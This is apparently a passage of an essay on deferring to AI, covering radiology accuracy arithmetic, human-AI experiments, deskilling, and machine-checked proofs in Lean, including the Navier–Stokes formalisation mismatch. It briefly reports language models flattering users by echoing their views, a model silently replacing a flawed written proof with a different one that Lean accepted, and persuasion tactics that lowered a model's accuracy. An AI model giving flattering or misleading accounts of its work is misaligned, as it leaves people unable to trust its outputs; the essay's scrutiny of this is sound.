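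The label matters little to the radiologist's immediate decision, which depends on how often the program is right when she is wrong. It matters more when the patient asks questions. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She hasn't seen the test results and is relying on a competent colleague's word. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis but thinks she should not simply assert it, because an expert has to be able to answer questions about her judgement. A doctor who passes on a program's unexplained diagnosis is in the same position, except that she has no colleague to ask for an explanation.

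Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, go further than Lackey. They consider a doctor who relies on an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor cannot check the output, and the system could be malfunctioning. They conclude that even if the prediction is true, the doctor's belief in it depends too much on luck to count as knowledge. But doctors often have to act on less than knowledge, so this does not settle whether the doctor should use the prediction.

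### When to withhold deference

Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies the dispute to machines. He defines AI preemptionism as the view that the output of a recognised artificial authority should replace the user's own reasons. The view looks attractive because such a system can be more accurate than its user and never gets tired.

Lange thinks the standard objections to preemption are stronger for machines. Users impressed by a system's record may assume its output already reflects whatever they know. They also get fewer warnings when it fails. A human expert may hesitate or give an explanation that makes no sense, while a classifier produces wrong answers in the same form as right ones. And a doctor who defers to an unexplained output gives up her own reasons without getting any others to replace them.

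He proposes that users defer by default but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but outside the four situations his rule is simply to defer. The radiologist's disagreement would not put her in the third situation if she is right much less often than the program. She would need something like the old scar, which falls under the fourth.

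### Agreement and disagreement

Suppose the radiologist and the program each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The program is right 95% of the time and the radiologist 80%. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong on the cases that the program gets wrong. On average the results would be:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 760 | 40 |
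| Radiologist wrong | 190 | 10 |

The expert and the program agree in 770 cases and are right in 98.7% of those (760/770). They disagree in the other 230, where the program is right 82.6% of the time (190/230).

If the radiologist always defers to the program, she gets 950 answers right, and if she always overrides it, she gets 800. Weighing the two opinions by their records gives the same answers as deferring, because the odds that the program is right are 19 to 1 and the odds that she is right are 4 to 1. Raz was therefore correct that, without further information, nobody can beat the authority's record by sometimes siding against it.

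Full deference discards information about where the program's mistakes are. Forty of its 50 errors are among the 230 disagreements. Suppose a further test costs $500 and catches nine errors in ten, and an uncaught error costs $10,000. Someone who knows only that the program is wrong 5% of the time will expect a test to save $450 (0.05 × 0.9 × $10,000), less than its price, and will never order one. In a disagreement, the program is wrong 17.4% of the time, so the test saves about $1,565. Testing all 230 disagreements costs $115,000 and prevents $360,000 of losses. The radiologist's opinion is therefore worth $245,000 here, even though it never changes a verdict by itself.

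Overriding the program helps only if the radiologist can tell which disagreements she is right about. If she picks 40 of them at random, she will correct about 7 errors and introduce about 33, which lowers the number of correct readings from 950 to 924. To gain anything, she has to be right in more than half of the cases she overrides.

An expert who is less accurate than a program might still improve on its results by overriding it selectively, if her confidence varies. Suppose she is 99% reliable on 200 of 1,000 cases and about 75% reliable on the rest, for an average of 80%. If the program is right 95% of the time on both groups, she will be right in about 84% of their disagreements among the 200. Overriding the program only in those disagreements would raise the number of correct answers from 950 to 958. This small improvement would disappear if the program were nearly always right on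 the cases she finds easy.

All these figures change if the two tend to make the same mistakes. A program trained on radiologists' past diagnoses may have learned their errors, and a blurred image can mislead both. Keeping the two overall records at 95% and 80%, the effect of shared errors is:

| Cases both get wrong | Cases where they agree | Right when they agree | Program right when they disagree |
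|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent) | 770 | 98.7% | 82.6% |
| 40 | 830 | 95.2% | 94.1% |
| 50 (complete overlap) | 850 | 94.1% | 100% |

In the middle row, the radiologist's opinion is almost worthless as a check, because her agreement barely raises the program's 95% chance of being right. In the last row, she is wrong whenever the program is wrong, so the program is slightly less likely to be right when she agrees with it than when she disagrees.

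A hospital that knows the records of both the expert and the machine can estimate how often both are wrong without finding out who was right in each case. If that share is *b*, they disagree in 0.25 − 2*b* of cases. Disagreement in 23% of cases therefore implies independent errors, and 17% implies the overlap in the middle row. This works only while both records still reflect current performance.

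A rise in the rate of disagreement can also show that the program has begun to fail. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the program's accuracy drops to 70%, while the radiologist's stays at 80%. If their errors are still independent, they will now disagree in 38% of cases instead of 23%, and she will be right in 63% of those disagreements. She could detect the change by giving her own reading first in a random tenth of the cases. In 100 such cases she should expect about 38 disagreements, up from 23, which is too large a rise to put down to chance. A radiologist who had stopped forming her own opinion would see nothing unusual. This seems a better answer to Lange's worry about missing warnings than asking experts to weigh every output, which would tempt them to override a program that is usually right.

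### What happens in practice

Experts who work with machines often do worse than the machine would alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

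The average combines two very different results. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's alone by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. One plausible explanation is that people who know a subject well are also better at telling when to ignore the machine. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they involve older systems, and many participants were not experts.

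Doctors don't always benefit from a machine, even when its answers are good. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in an experiment with 180 radiologists. On average, seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate. They gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own readings and treated the two as independent when they overlapped. The middle row of the table is a warning against the second mistake. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct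 these mistakes, it would usually be better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI.

Other experiments show too much deference. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

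Training does not reliably prevent experts from following a machine's wrong advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI to diagnose six cases with a language model's advice available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, against 85% for the others.

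Dividing the work by case has had better results. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which an AI system first rated the risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the system's marks to help them. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm, so the later results, published in January 2026, are more informative. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were slightly less common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show how well the radiologists judged when to overrule the system.

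### Loss of skill

An expert's second opinion is useful only while the expert remains good at the job. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a decline in doctors' skill. Four Polish centres had introduced a system that highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

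Before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. This drop of six percentage points is large for such a short time, and chance alone would rarely produce it.

The study does not establish that the system caused the decline. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use it, and the two groups of patients may have differed. The centres also became busier, with the number of colonoscopies, including those done with the system, rising from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with the system's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it before. Loss of skill alone would not easily explain that, which suggests that something else had changed.

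If the radiologist in the worked example lost skill and her accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, she and the program would disagree in 320 cases instead of 230, and those cases would contain 35 of the program's errors instead of 40. The hospital would pay for more tests and catch fewer mistakes. Her loss of skill would matter more if the program failed on the new scanner, because she would then be no more accurate than the program.

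Lange argues that his rule protects against this, since experts have to stay engaged to notice when one of the four exceptions applies. But experts who defer by default have few occasions to practise. Reading a random sample of cases without the machine would give them regular practice and supply the figures needed to watch for failure. Determining how large the sample must be to preserve a skill would take evidence that the colonoscopy study can't provide.

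### Choosing a machine as a novice would

In the example so far, the radiologist knows that the program is right 95% of the time. But an expert who encounters a new machine has to find out whether it is better, and can use Goldman's five sources of evidence for novices.

A track record is the best evidence of a machine's reliability when the tests cover the question at hand. Appraisals by regulators and independent testers are also useful, but they apply only to the version that was tested. Because a developer can replace a model overnight, these appraisals may go out of date much sooner than a surgeon's certificate, which remains informative for years.

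A user can put a question to five language models in a minute, but agreement among them is hard to interpret because they have learned from much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Conflicts of interest are another problem. Lange suggests that artificial authorities may have fewer of them because they face no social or economic pressure, but their developers do face such pressure, and language models tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear. If an expert mentions her own diagnosis before asking for the model's, the model may just repeat it. Their agreement would then look like the 98.7% case in the worked example but would be very weak evidence that the diagnosis is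 correct.

That leaves arguments, which Lackey relies on even more than Goldman does. She says that people who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell which one explains the subject better, listens better and is more open-minded. But a language model can be patient, clear and attentive on any subject and on either side of a question. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that even displaying a model's reasoning steps encourages people to see the model as superior and defer to it.

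In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, published a preprint called *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is especially poor evidence of knowledge, because persuading someone to donate does not require knowing more than they do about anything.

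The experiments measured persuasion, not whether the more persuasive side was right. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), also measured accuracy in political conversations between AI models and nearly 77,000 people. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade by offering as much information as possible, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

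Persuasive machines can also be accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk to people about conspiracy theories they believed. The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, and a professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the model's claims as true. But the researchers had told the model to argue against the theories. Its success shows that it could argue well for a true conclusion someone else had chosen, not that whatever it argues for is likely to be true.

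Winning an argument is evidence of being right only if the speaker wins more often when right than when wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a human expert wins 80% of arguments when right and 40% when wrong, while a machine wins 90% when right and 80% when wrong. A listener who starts with even odds that the speaker is right should move to 2 to 1, or about 67%, after the expert wins, but only to 9 to 8, or about 53%, after the machine wins. A machine can therefore be more convincing than an expert even though each of its wins is weaker evidence that it is right.

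An expert who can check the individual steps in a machine's reasoning relies less on knowing whether machines or experts perform better overall. If a program classifies a shadow on a scan as a scar rather than a tumour, the radiologist can look up whether the patient had surgery there. A record of the operation would support the diagnosis even if the program explained it poorly.

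## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

In principle, other mathematicians can check every step of a mathematical proof. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Their proof of this result, the four-colour theorem, had far too many steps for anyone to check by hand.

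If the four colour theorem were false, some maps would need a fifth colour, and one of those would have the fewest countries. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then took about 1,200 hours to show, for each arrangement, that four colours are enough for any map containing it if they are enough for every smaller map. Four colours are enough for every map smaller than the smallest exception, so they would be enough for that map too, which is a contradiction.

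### Does a proof have to be surveyable?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that it is right. Nobody had done so for the computer's part of the four-colour proof. Mathematicians believed that part because computers and their programs usually work, which is the kind of evidence that supports a result in physics. Tymoczko thought that by accepting the theorem they had changed what they meant by a proof, though he did not ask them to reject it.

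Tymoczko imagined mathematicians on Mars who revere a genius called Simon. At first Simon publishes ordinary proofs. Later he leaves out the ones that are too long to print and tells his colleagues that he has checked them. They accept these results too, under the heading "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

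Paul Teller replied a year later that people need to survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, but that being surveyable is not part of what makes it one. On this view, computers give mathematicians a new way of checking proofs, not a new kind of proof. Teller's view seems better, because mathematicians can survey a proof and still miss a mistake. Any mathematician could read the proof of the four-colour theorem that Alfred Kempe published in 1879, but eleven years passed before Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake in it.

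In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge asked whether relying on a computer makes mathematical knowledge empirical. A mathematician near the end of a long proof relies on her memory of having proved the early steps. Her memory might be wrong, but she can rely on it without first studying its accuracy, and her conclusion is still mathematical knowledge. Like Reid, Burge thinks people may trust what they are told by default, and he extends this to computers' results. People have a reason to doubt a language model's proof, however, since the model can write a false proof as fluently as a true one. Burge's argument therefore supports relying on programs that check steps more than on programs that write arguments.

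Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture shows how hard such work can be to survey. Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no packing of equal spheres fills more of space than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%. Hales completed a proof in 1998 with his student Samuel Ferguson and sent it to the *Annals of Mathematics*. It had about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. After several years, the head of a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005.

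Hales had by then started a project to check the whole proof with proof assistants, and he and 21 colleagues finished it in 2014. Georges Gonthier had already done the same for the four-colour theorem in 2005. Hales's team removed the remaining doubt about the conjecture. But they had reorganised the argument before formalising it and had corrected errors in the original, so the computer checked a slightly different proof from the one the referees had read.

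### How Lean checks a proof

Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes it in *Lean* (2026) as both a programming language and a proof assistant. A user starts with definitions. In an example from de Moura's slides, a whole number *n* is odd if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = 2*k* + 1. In Lean this becomes:

`def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1`

The user then states the theorem, using only terms that Lean's library or the user has already defined. Here the theorem is that the square of an odd number is odd:

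`odd n → odd (n * n)`

To prove this, write the odd number *n* as 2*k* + 1, where *k* is a whole number. Then *n*² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, which is odd because 2*k*² + 2*k* is also a whole number. For example, when *n* is 7, *k* is 3 and 2*k*² + 2*k* is 24, so *n*² is 2 × 24 + 1 = 49. People rarely write out such a proof in full. They give Lean short commands called tactics, such as one that simplifies an equation, and Lean uses these to build a proof object in which every inference is explicit.

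A small program called the kernel then checks each inference in the proof object against the rules of Lean's logic. The check is the same whether a professor, a tactic or a language model produced the object. A faulty tactic can fail to find a proof, but it can't get a bad one accepted unless the kernel is faulty too. So users who rely on a 17-million-line proof need to trust a far smaller program, the kernel.

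Users have to rule out two easy ways to cheat. The first is to use Lean's keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof so that people can work on other parts first. A file containing it still compiles, though with a warning. The second is to declare a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Declaring that 0 = 1, for example, would let a user prove any mathematical statement. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and for ordinary mathematics the list should contain no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

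The checking software can also have bugs. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean displaying a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*). The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

People checking the Riemann proof took precautions against cheating and bugs. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. They ran the checks on this export, which is inert data, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. Several checkers written by different people in different programming languages accepted it. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they never accept a false theorem, assuming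 ordinary set theory is sound.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had confirmed that the five main theorems use only the three standard axioms. He also found that all 175,187 modules of the code passed Lean's own kernel. The communities' statement listed that kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reported a day later that its check of the complete export was still running. The discrepancy matters little, because the independent checkers had already accepted the whole export.

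### What people still have to judge

The kernel checks only whether a proof follows the rules. People have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended, whether the formal proof matches any written one, and whether the result is worth having.

A small error in a definition can make a theorem worthless. If the definition of "odd" allowed *k* to be a fraction, every whole number would be odd (4 = 2 × 1.5 + 1). The theorem about squares would still be true, and Lean would accept a proof of it, but it would no longer be about odd numbers. The risk was low for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's library, Mathlib, already contained a formal statement of it that experts had vetted. The communities put this statement in a separate file that imported nothing from Alpöge's code. Two independent tools then confirmed that his theorem matched this statement exactly.

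A formal statement can also be weaker than the problem people had in mind. The physicists reviewing OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof released Lean code for an existence theorem. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem excludes this kind of existence result. Such a result shows that some limiting theory exists but establishes too little about what that theory is like. If Woit is right, the proof could contain no errors and still not solve the part of the problem OpenAI said it had solved.

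A correct solution to the right problem may still teach people little. In a passage quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI said it had established statements C and D of the official Navier–Stokes problem. Proving these requires an example in which the equations of fluid flow break down, and the example may include an outside force that stirs the fluid. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), calls the example highly unphysical. He thinks it is probably also unstable, meaning that a slight disturbance would destroy it, though nobody has shown this. He thinks we would learn much more from a proof that the equations do not break down outside some exceptional set of starting conditions.

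Klainerman also compares two pieces of work on fifth-degree equations. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula solves them using only arithmetic and roots. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Galois's theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, but a kernel's check would not have reflected this difference.

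### When the formal proof is a different proof

The Cambridge team that found the mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work focused on whether a formal proof matches the written one. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalisation (formalisation by AI).

In the easier task, the AI receives a written proof and a correct translation of the theorem's statement into Lean, and has to produce a formal proof that Lean accepts without "sorry" or extra axioms. The harder task is to translate a whole text, including every definition, theorem and proof, without changing its meaning. If the purpose is to validate the written proofs, the formal arguments also have to correspond to them.

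Companies can automate the easier task with a loop in which the AI writes a formal proof using the written one as a guide, runs Lean, and revises until Lean accepts the proof. The loop doesn't check whether the formal proof follows the written one. If the written proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues show this with a school-level theorem. Let *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. Then *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model, this false proof:

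*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² ≥ 0, because both factors are nonnegative when *x* ≥ −1.

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *x*³ + *x*² − *x* − 1, which differs from *p*(*x*): at *x* = 0 it equals −1, while *p*(0) = 1. The reason given is also wrong, since *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is below 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), where the square can't be negative and *x* + 1 is nonnegative for every *x* in question. When asked to write the false argument as a Lean proof, the model used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the formal proof is valid, but anyone who took this as confirmation of the written proof would believe a false factorisation.

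In another of their examples, the written proof was correct, but the model replaced it with a shorter one. Both theorems are easy enough that a reader could notice the change. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is harder to check, and Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reported that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking.

One mismatch concerns an estimate in Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper. The lemma is about an equation *N*φ = *F* on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. *F* is a known function, and *N* measures how fast φ changes in one fixed direction. The estimate limits the size of the solution, written *N*⁻¹*F*, in terms of *F*. Let ‖*F*‖ᵣ be the largest value that *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *r* reaches. For each whole number *m*, the paper and the closest Lean results give these bounds:

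- Paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

*C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants that do not depend on *F*. The paper's bound requires four more derivatives of *F* than it controls in the solution. The Lean bound requires five, which makes it weaker. If *F* is a simple wave that repeats 1,000 times across the torus, each extra derivative multiplies its size by 2π × 1,000, so the norm on the right is about 6,300 times larger in the Lean version.

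The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both split *F* into waves of frequency *k*. Solving the equation can multiply a wave's size by about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives of the solution multiplies it by up to about |*k*|ᵐ. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|*k*|ᵐ⁺⁴, so their contributions to the solution's derivatives shrink like 1/|*k*|³. On a two-dimensional torus, the number of waves with frequency near *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/*r*², which is finite. The Lean code makes the contributions shrink like 1/|*k*|⁴, which is faster than the sum needs and requires *F* to have *m* + 5 bounded derivatives.

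This outline suggests that the paper's stronger estimate is correct, and a specialist could confirm it quickly. But Lean has not confirmed it. The mismatch shows that the two arguments differ, but not that either contains a mistake.

Another, deeper mismatch is in how the paper and the Lean proof bound a pressure term. To show that two solutions of the fluid equations are the same, OpenAI's paper has to limit a term involving the difference between their pressures. Its bound depends on a quantity *B*, which measures the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound depends on both *B* and a quantity *A*, which measures how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The paper limits *B* in terms of *A*, so *B* can be replaced with *A*, but this doesn't allow *A* to be removed from the Lean bound to recover the paper's.

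The arguments behind the two bounds also differ. The paper cites a known theorem about an operation on functions, while the Lean proof needs only a simpler version of that theorem, an approach that may have been easier to formalise. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, since it covers every moment in the period and the paper's bound covers "almost every" moment.

Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code does not certify OpenAI's written proof, and they take no position on whether that proof is correct. They conclude that it needs the same peer review as any other proof. OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova, and told Hindustan Times that its models may have found two distinct proofs. This is plausible, since OpenAI says that an internal model found the written proof and that GPT-6 Astra then produced the formal one in a further 17 hours.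 But if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only the formal one, and Bastounis and colleagues are right that the code does not certify the written one.

### How hard is faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the harder task of translating a whole text. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of these polynomials, *p*, the author defines *n* as the smallest whole number for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no whole-number solution. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and notes that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

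The remark makes sense only if *n* exists, though it looks trivial. If *p* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, then *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 is a solution for every *n*, so no *n* lacks a solution and *r* is undefined. A careless translation into Lean compiles anyway. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so the code silently makes *n* equal 0 and *r* equal 1, and the identity becomes 4 = 4.

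On their account, a faithful translator has to detect this and refuse. They prove that no program can always determine when to refuse if there are nine or more unknowns besides *n*. Even Turing's kind of oracle, which can determine whether any program ever stops, would not be enough. A translator could use it to check, for each *n*, whether a search for solutions would stop, and so whether that *n* has a solution. Finding an *n* without one would show that the definition works. But if every *n* had a solution, the translator would go on checking forever. Bastounis and colleagues add further layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition to construct versions that defeat stronger and stronger oracles. This is what they mean by saying that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem.

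The theorem rules out a program that gives the right answer for every possible text. It allows a program that is never wrong but sometimes replies that it can't tell. Similarly, no program can decide in every case whether another will stop, yet people regularly prove that particular programs stop. Most mathematical papers are also easier cases than the imaginary textbook, because authors are supposed to prove that the objects they define exist.

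A translator also may not have to settle whether *n* exists. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "the present King of France is bald" asserts that there is exactly one such king and that he is bald, so the sentence is false. A translator could treat the textbook the same way and mechanically write "there is a smallest such *n*, and the identity holds for it" for every polynomial on the list. Lean would then accept a proof only if someone established that *n* exists. P. F. Strawson objected to Russell in 1950 that such a sentence presupposes that the king exists, and is neither true nor false if he doesn't. Bastounis and colleagues, who call the problem one of presupposition, are closer to Strawson. On Russell's reading, the translation is easy and the hard part is finding the proof, as mathematicians already expected.

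The theorem does not explain what happened with the Navier–Stokes proof either, because the fifth derivative did not arise from an undecidable question. The formal proof departed from the paper because nothing required it to follow the paper, and a developer could change that by asking for a formal counterpart of each numbered lemma. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two doubtful passages, it took about three minutes to describe each mismatch. Someone still had to confirm its answers, but comparing two short formulas is much easier than reading the whole proof.

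Asking another AI to judge whether a translation is faithful has worked less well on a large scale. In spring 2026 Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, relying mainly on AI systems to check the meaning. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Lean users soon found serious errors. One of them examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and found none without a fatal error.

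### How much confidence a successful check gives

A check gives the most confidence in the theorem itself. If experts have vetted the formal statement, several independent checkers have accepted the proof and it uses only the standard axioms, an error is very unlikely. The Riemann proof meets these conditions, and its conclusion is probably less likely to be wrong than many published theorems whose proofs only two or three people have read closely.

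A machine-checked proof supports the written proof much less than it supports the theorem. Suppose mathematicians think there is a 60% chance that a written proof is correct and an 80% chance that its theorem is true, whether or not that proof works. If they learn only that the theorem is true, the chance that the written proof is correct rises to 75% (0.6/0.8). If they had already thought the theorem 95% likely, it would rise only to 63%.

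They may also learn something from an AI's success when it used the written proof as a guide. In the same 60% and 80% case, suppose the AI succeeds nine times in ten when the written proof is correct, but only three times in ten when the theorem is true and the written proof is wrong. Its success then raises the chance that the written proof is correct to 90%, or 0.54/(0.54 + 0.06). A stronger AI that succeeds nine times in ten in both cases would leave the chance at 75%, because its success would not depend on whether that proof is correct. So as AI gets better at formalising proofs, a successful formalisation becomes weaker evidence that the written proof is correct.

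Confidence in an intermediate lemma depends on whether the same lemma appears in the Lean code. If it does, and someone has confirmed that the two statements match, the lemma is as secure as the main theorem. If the code contains only a weaker version, Lean supports only that version, and if the code takes another route, Lean gives the written lemma no direct support. This matters because mathematicians often reuse lemmas in work unrelated to the original theorem. For a function with only four bounded derivatives, a mathematician could apply the paper's estimate with *m* = 0 but not the Lean version, and would have to check the paper's proof of the estimate themselves.

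## What did mathematicians do with machine proofs they could not read?

At the beginning of 2026, experts could still go through a machine's proofs one at a time. Later that year, AI companies released proofs faster than experts could read them, and experts found some of the papers almost unreadable.

### First Proof

Eleven mathematicians launched First Proof, an experiment to test how well AI models could answer research questions on their own. Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) reports that they chose ten problems they had recently solved but not published, each with a solution of no more than about five pages. They encrypted the solutions, posted the problems on 5 February and planned to reveal the solutions on 13 February. Models were therefore unlikely to find the answers online, much as CASP's competitors cannot look up unpublished protein structures.

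Marking the answers took more work than in CASP, where assessors can calculate how far a predicted protein structure is from the measured one. A theorem may have several correct proofs, so experts had to read each attempt. According to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), none of the organisers had ties to AI companies, which sometimes pay mathematicians about $5,000 for a test problem. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, who started the project, had declined one such offer because he wanted an independent and public effort.

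The publicly available models the organisers tried gave confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. OpenAI then published attempts at all ten by an unreleased model. The company first thought six were probably correct, but lowered this to five after outside mathematicians found a flaw in one. Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, produced solutions to six problems and returned none for the other four. A majority of the experts Google consulted accepted each of the six solutions, though they were not unanimous about one.

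Someone who believed every proof would have been right two times in ten with the public models, five in ten with OpenAI's and six in six with Aletheia. A system that sometimes returns no answer can save readers a lot of time checking false proofs. But six correct proofs are weak evidence that the next one will be correct, because a system that was wrong 39% of the time would still get six in a row right about once in twenty tries.

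The organisers set a second batch of problems in the spring. Howlett (2026) reported on 10 June, in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, that the best model got six or seven of the ten right. By then companies were also announcing results on problems that nobody had solved, so there was no encrypted solution to compare with the machine's. In May, for example, OpenAI said that an internal model had disproved a long-standing conjecture, according to Johnson (2026) in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

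### The Leiden Declaration

On 2 June a working group of 16 academics published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and more than 2,600 people signed. According to the declaration, a proof should make its conclusion certain and help people understand why it is true. Proofs may be very long or difficult, but following them should not require secret knowledge or equipment. The group feared that AI would undermine these values by producing arguments that are hard to tell from real proofs.

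The Declaration asks authors to disclose their use of AI and to take full responsibility for the correctness of their arguments and citations. It also asks them to try to find the earlier work that a model drew on, and to say so in the paper if they cannot trace it. It calls on professional organisations to lead in setting rules for publishing and reviewing, which might require a human description of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, or outside review before submission. Under its recommendations, these organisations would also insist that results appear in peer-reviewed venues, with press releases and blog posts only as a supplement.

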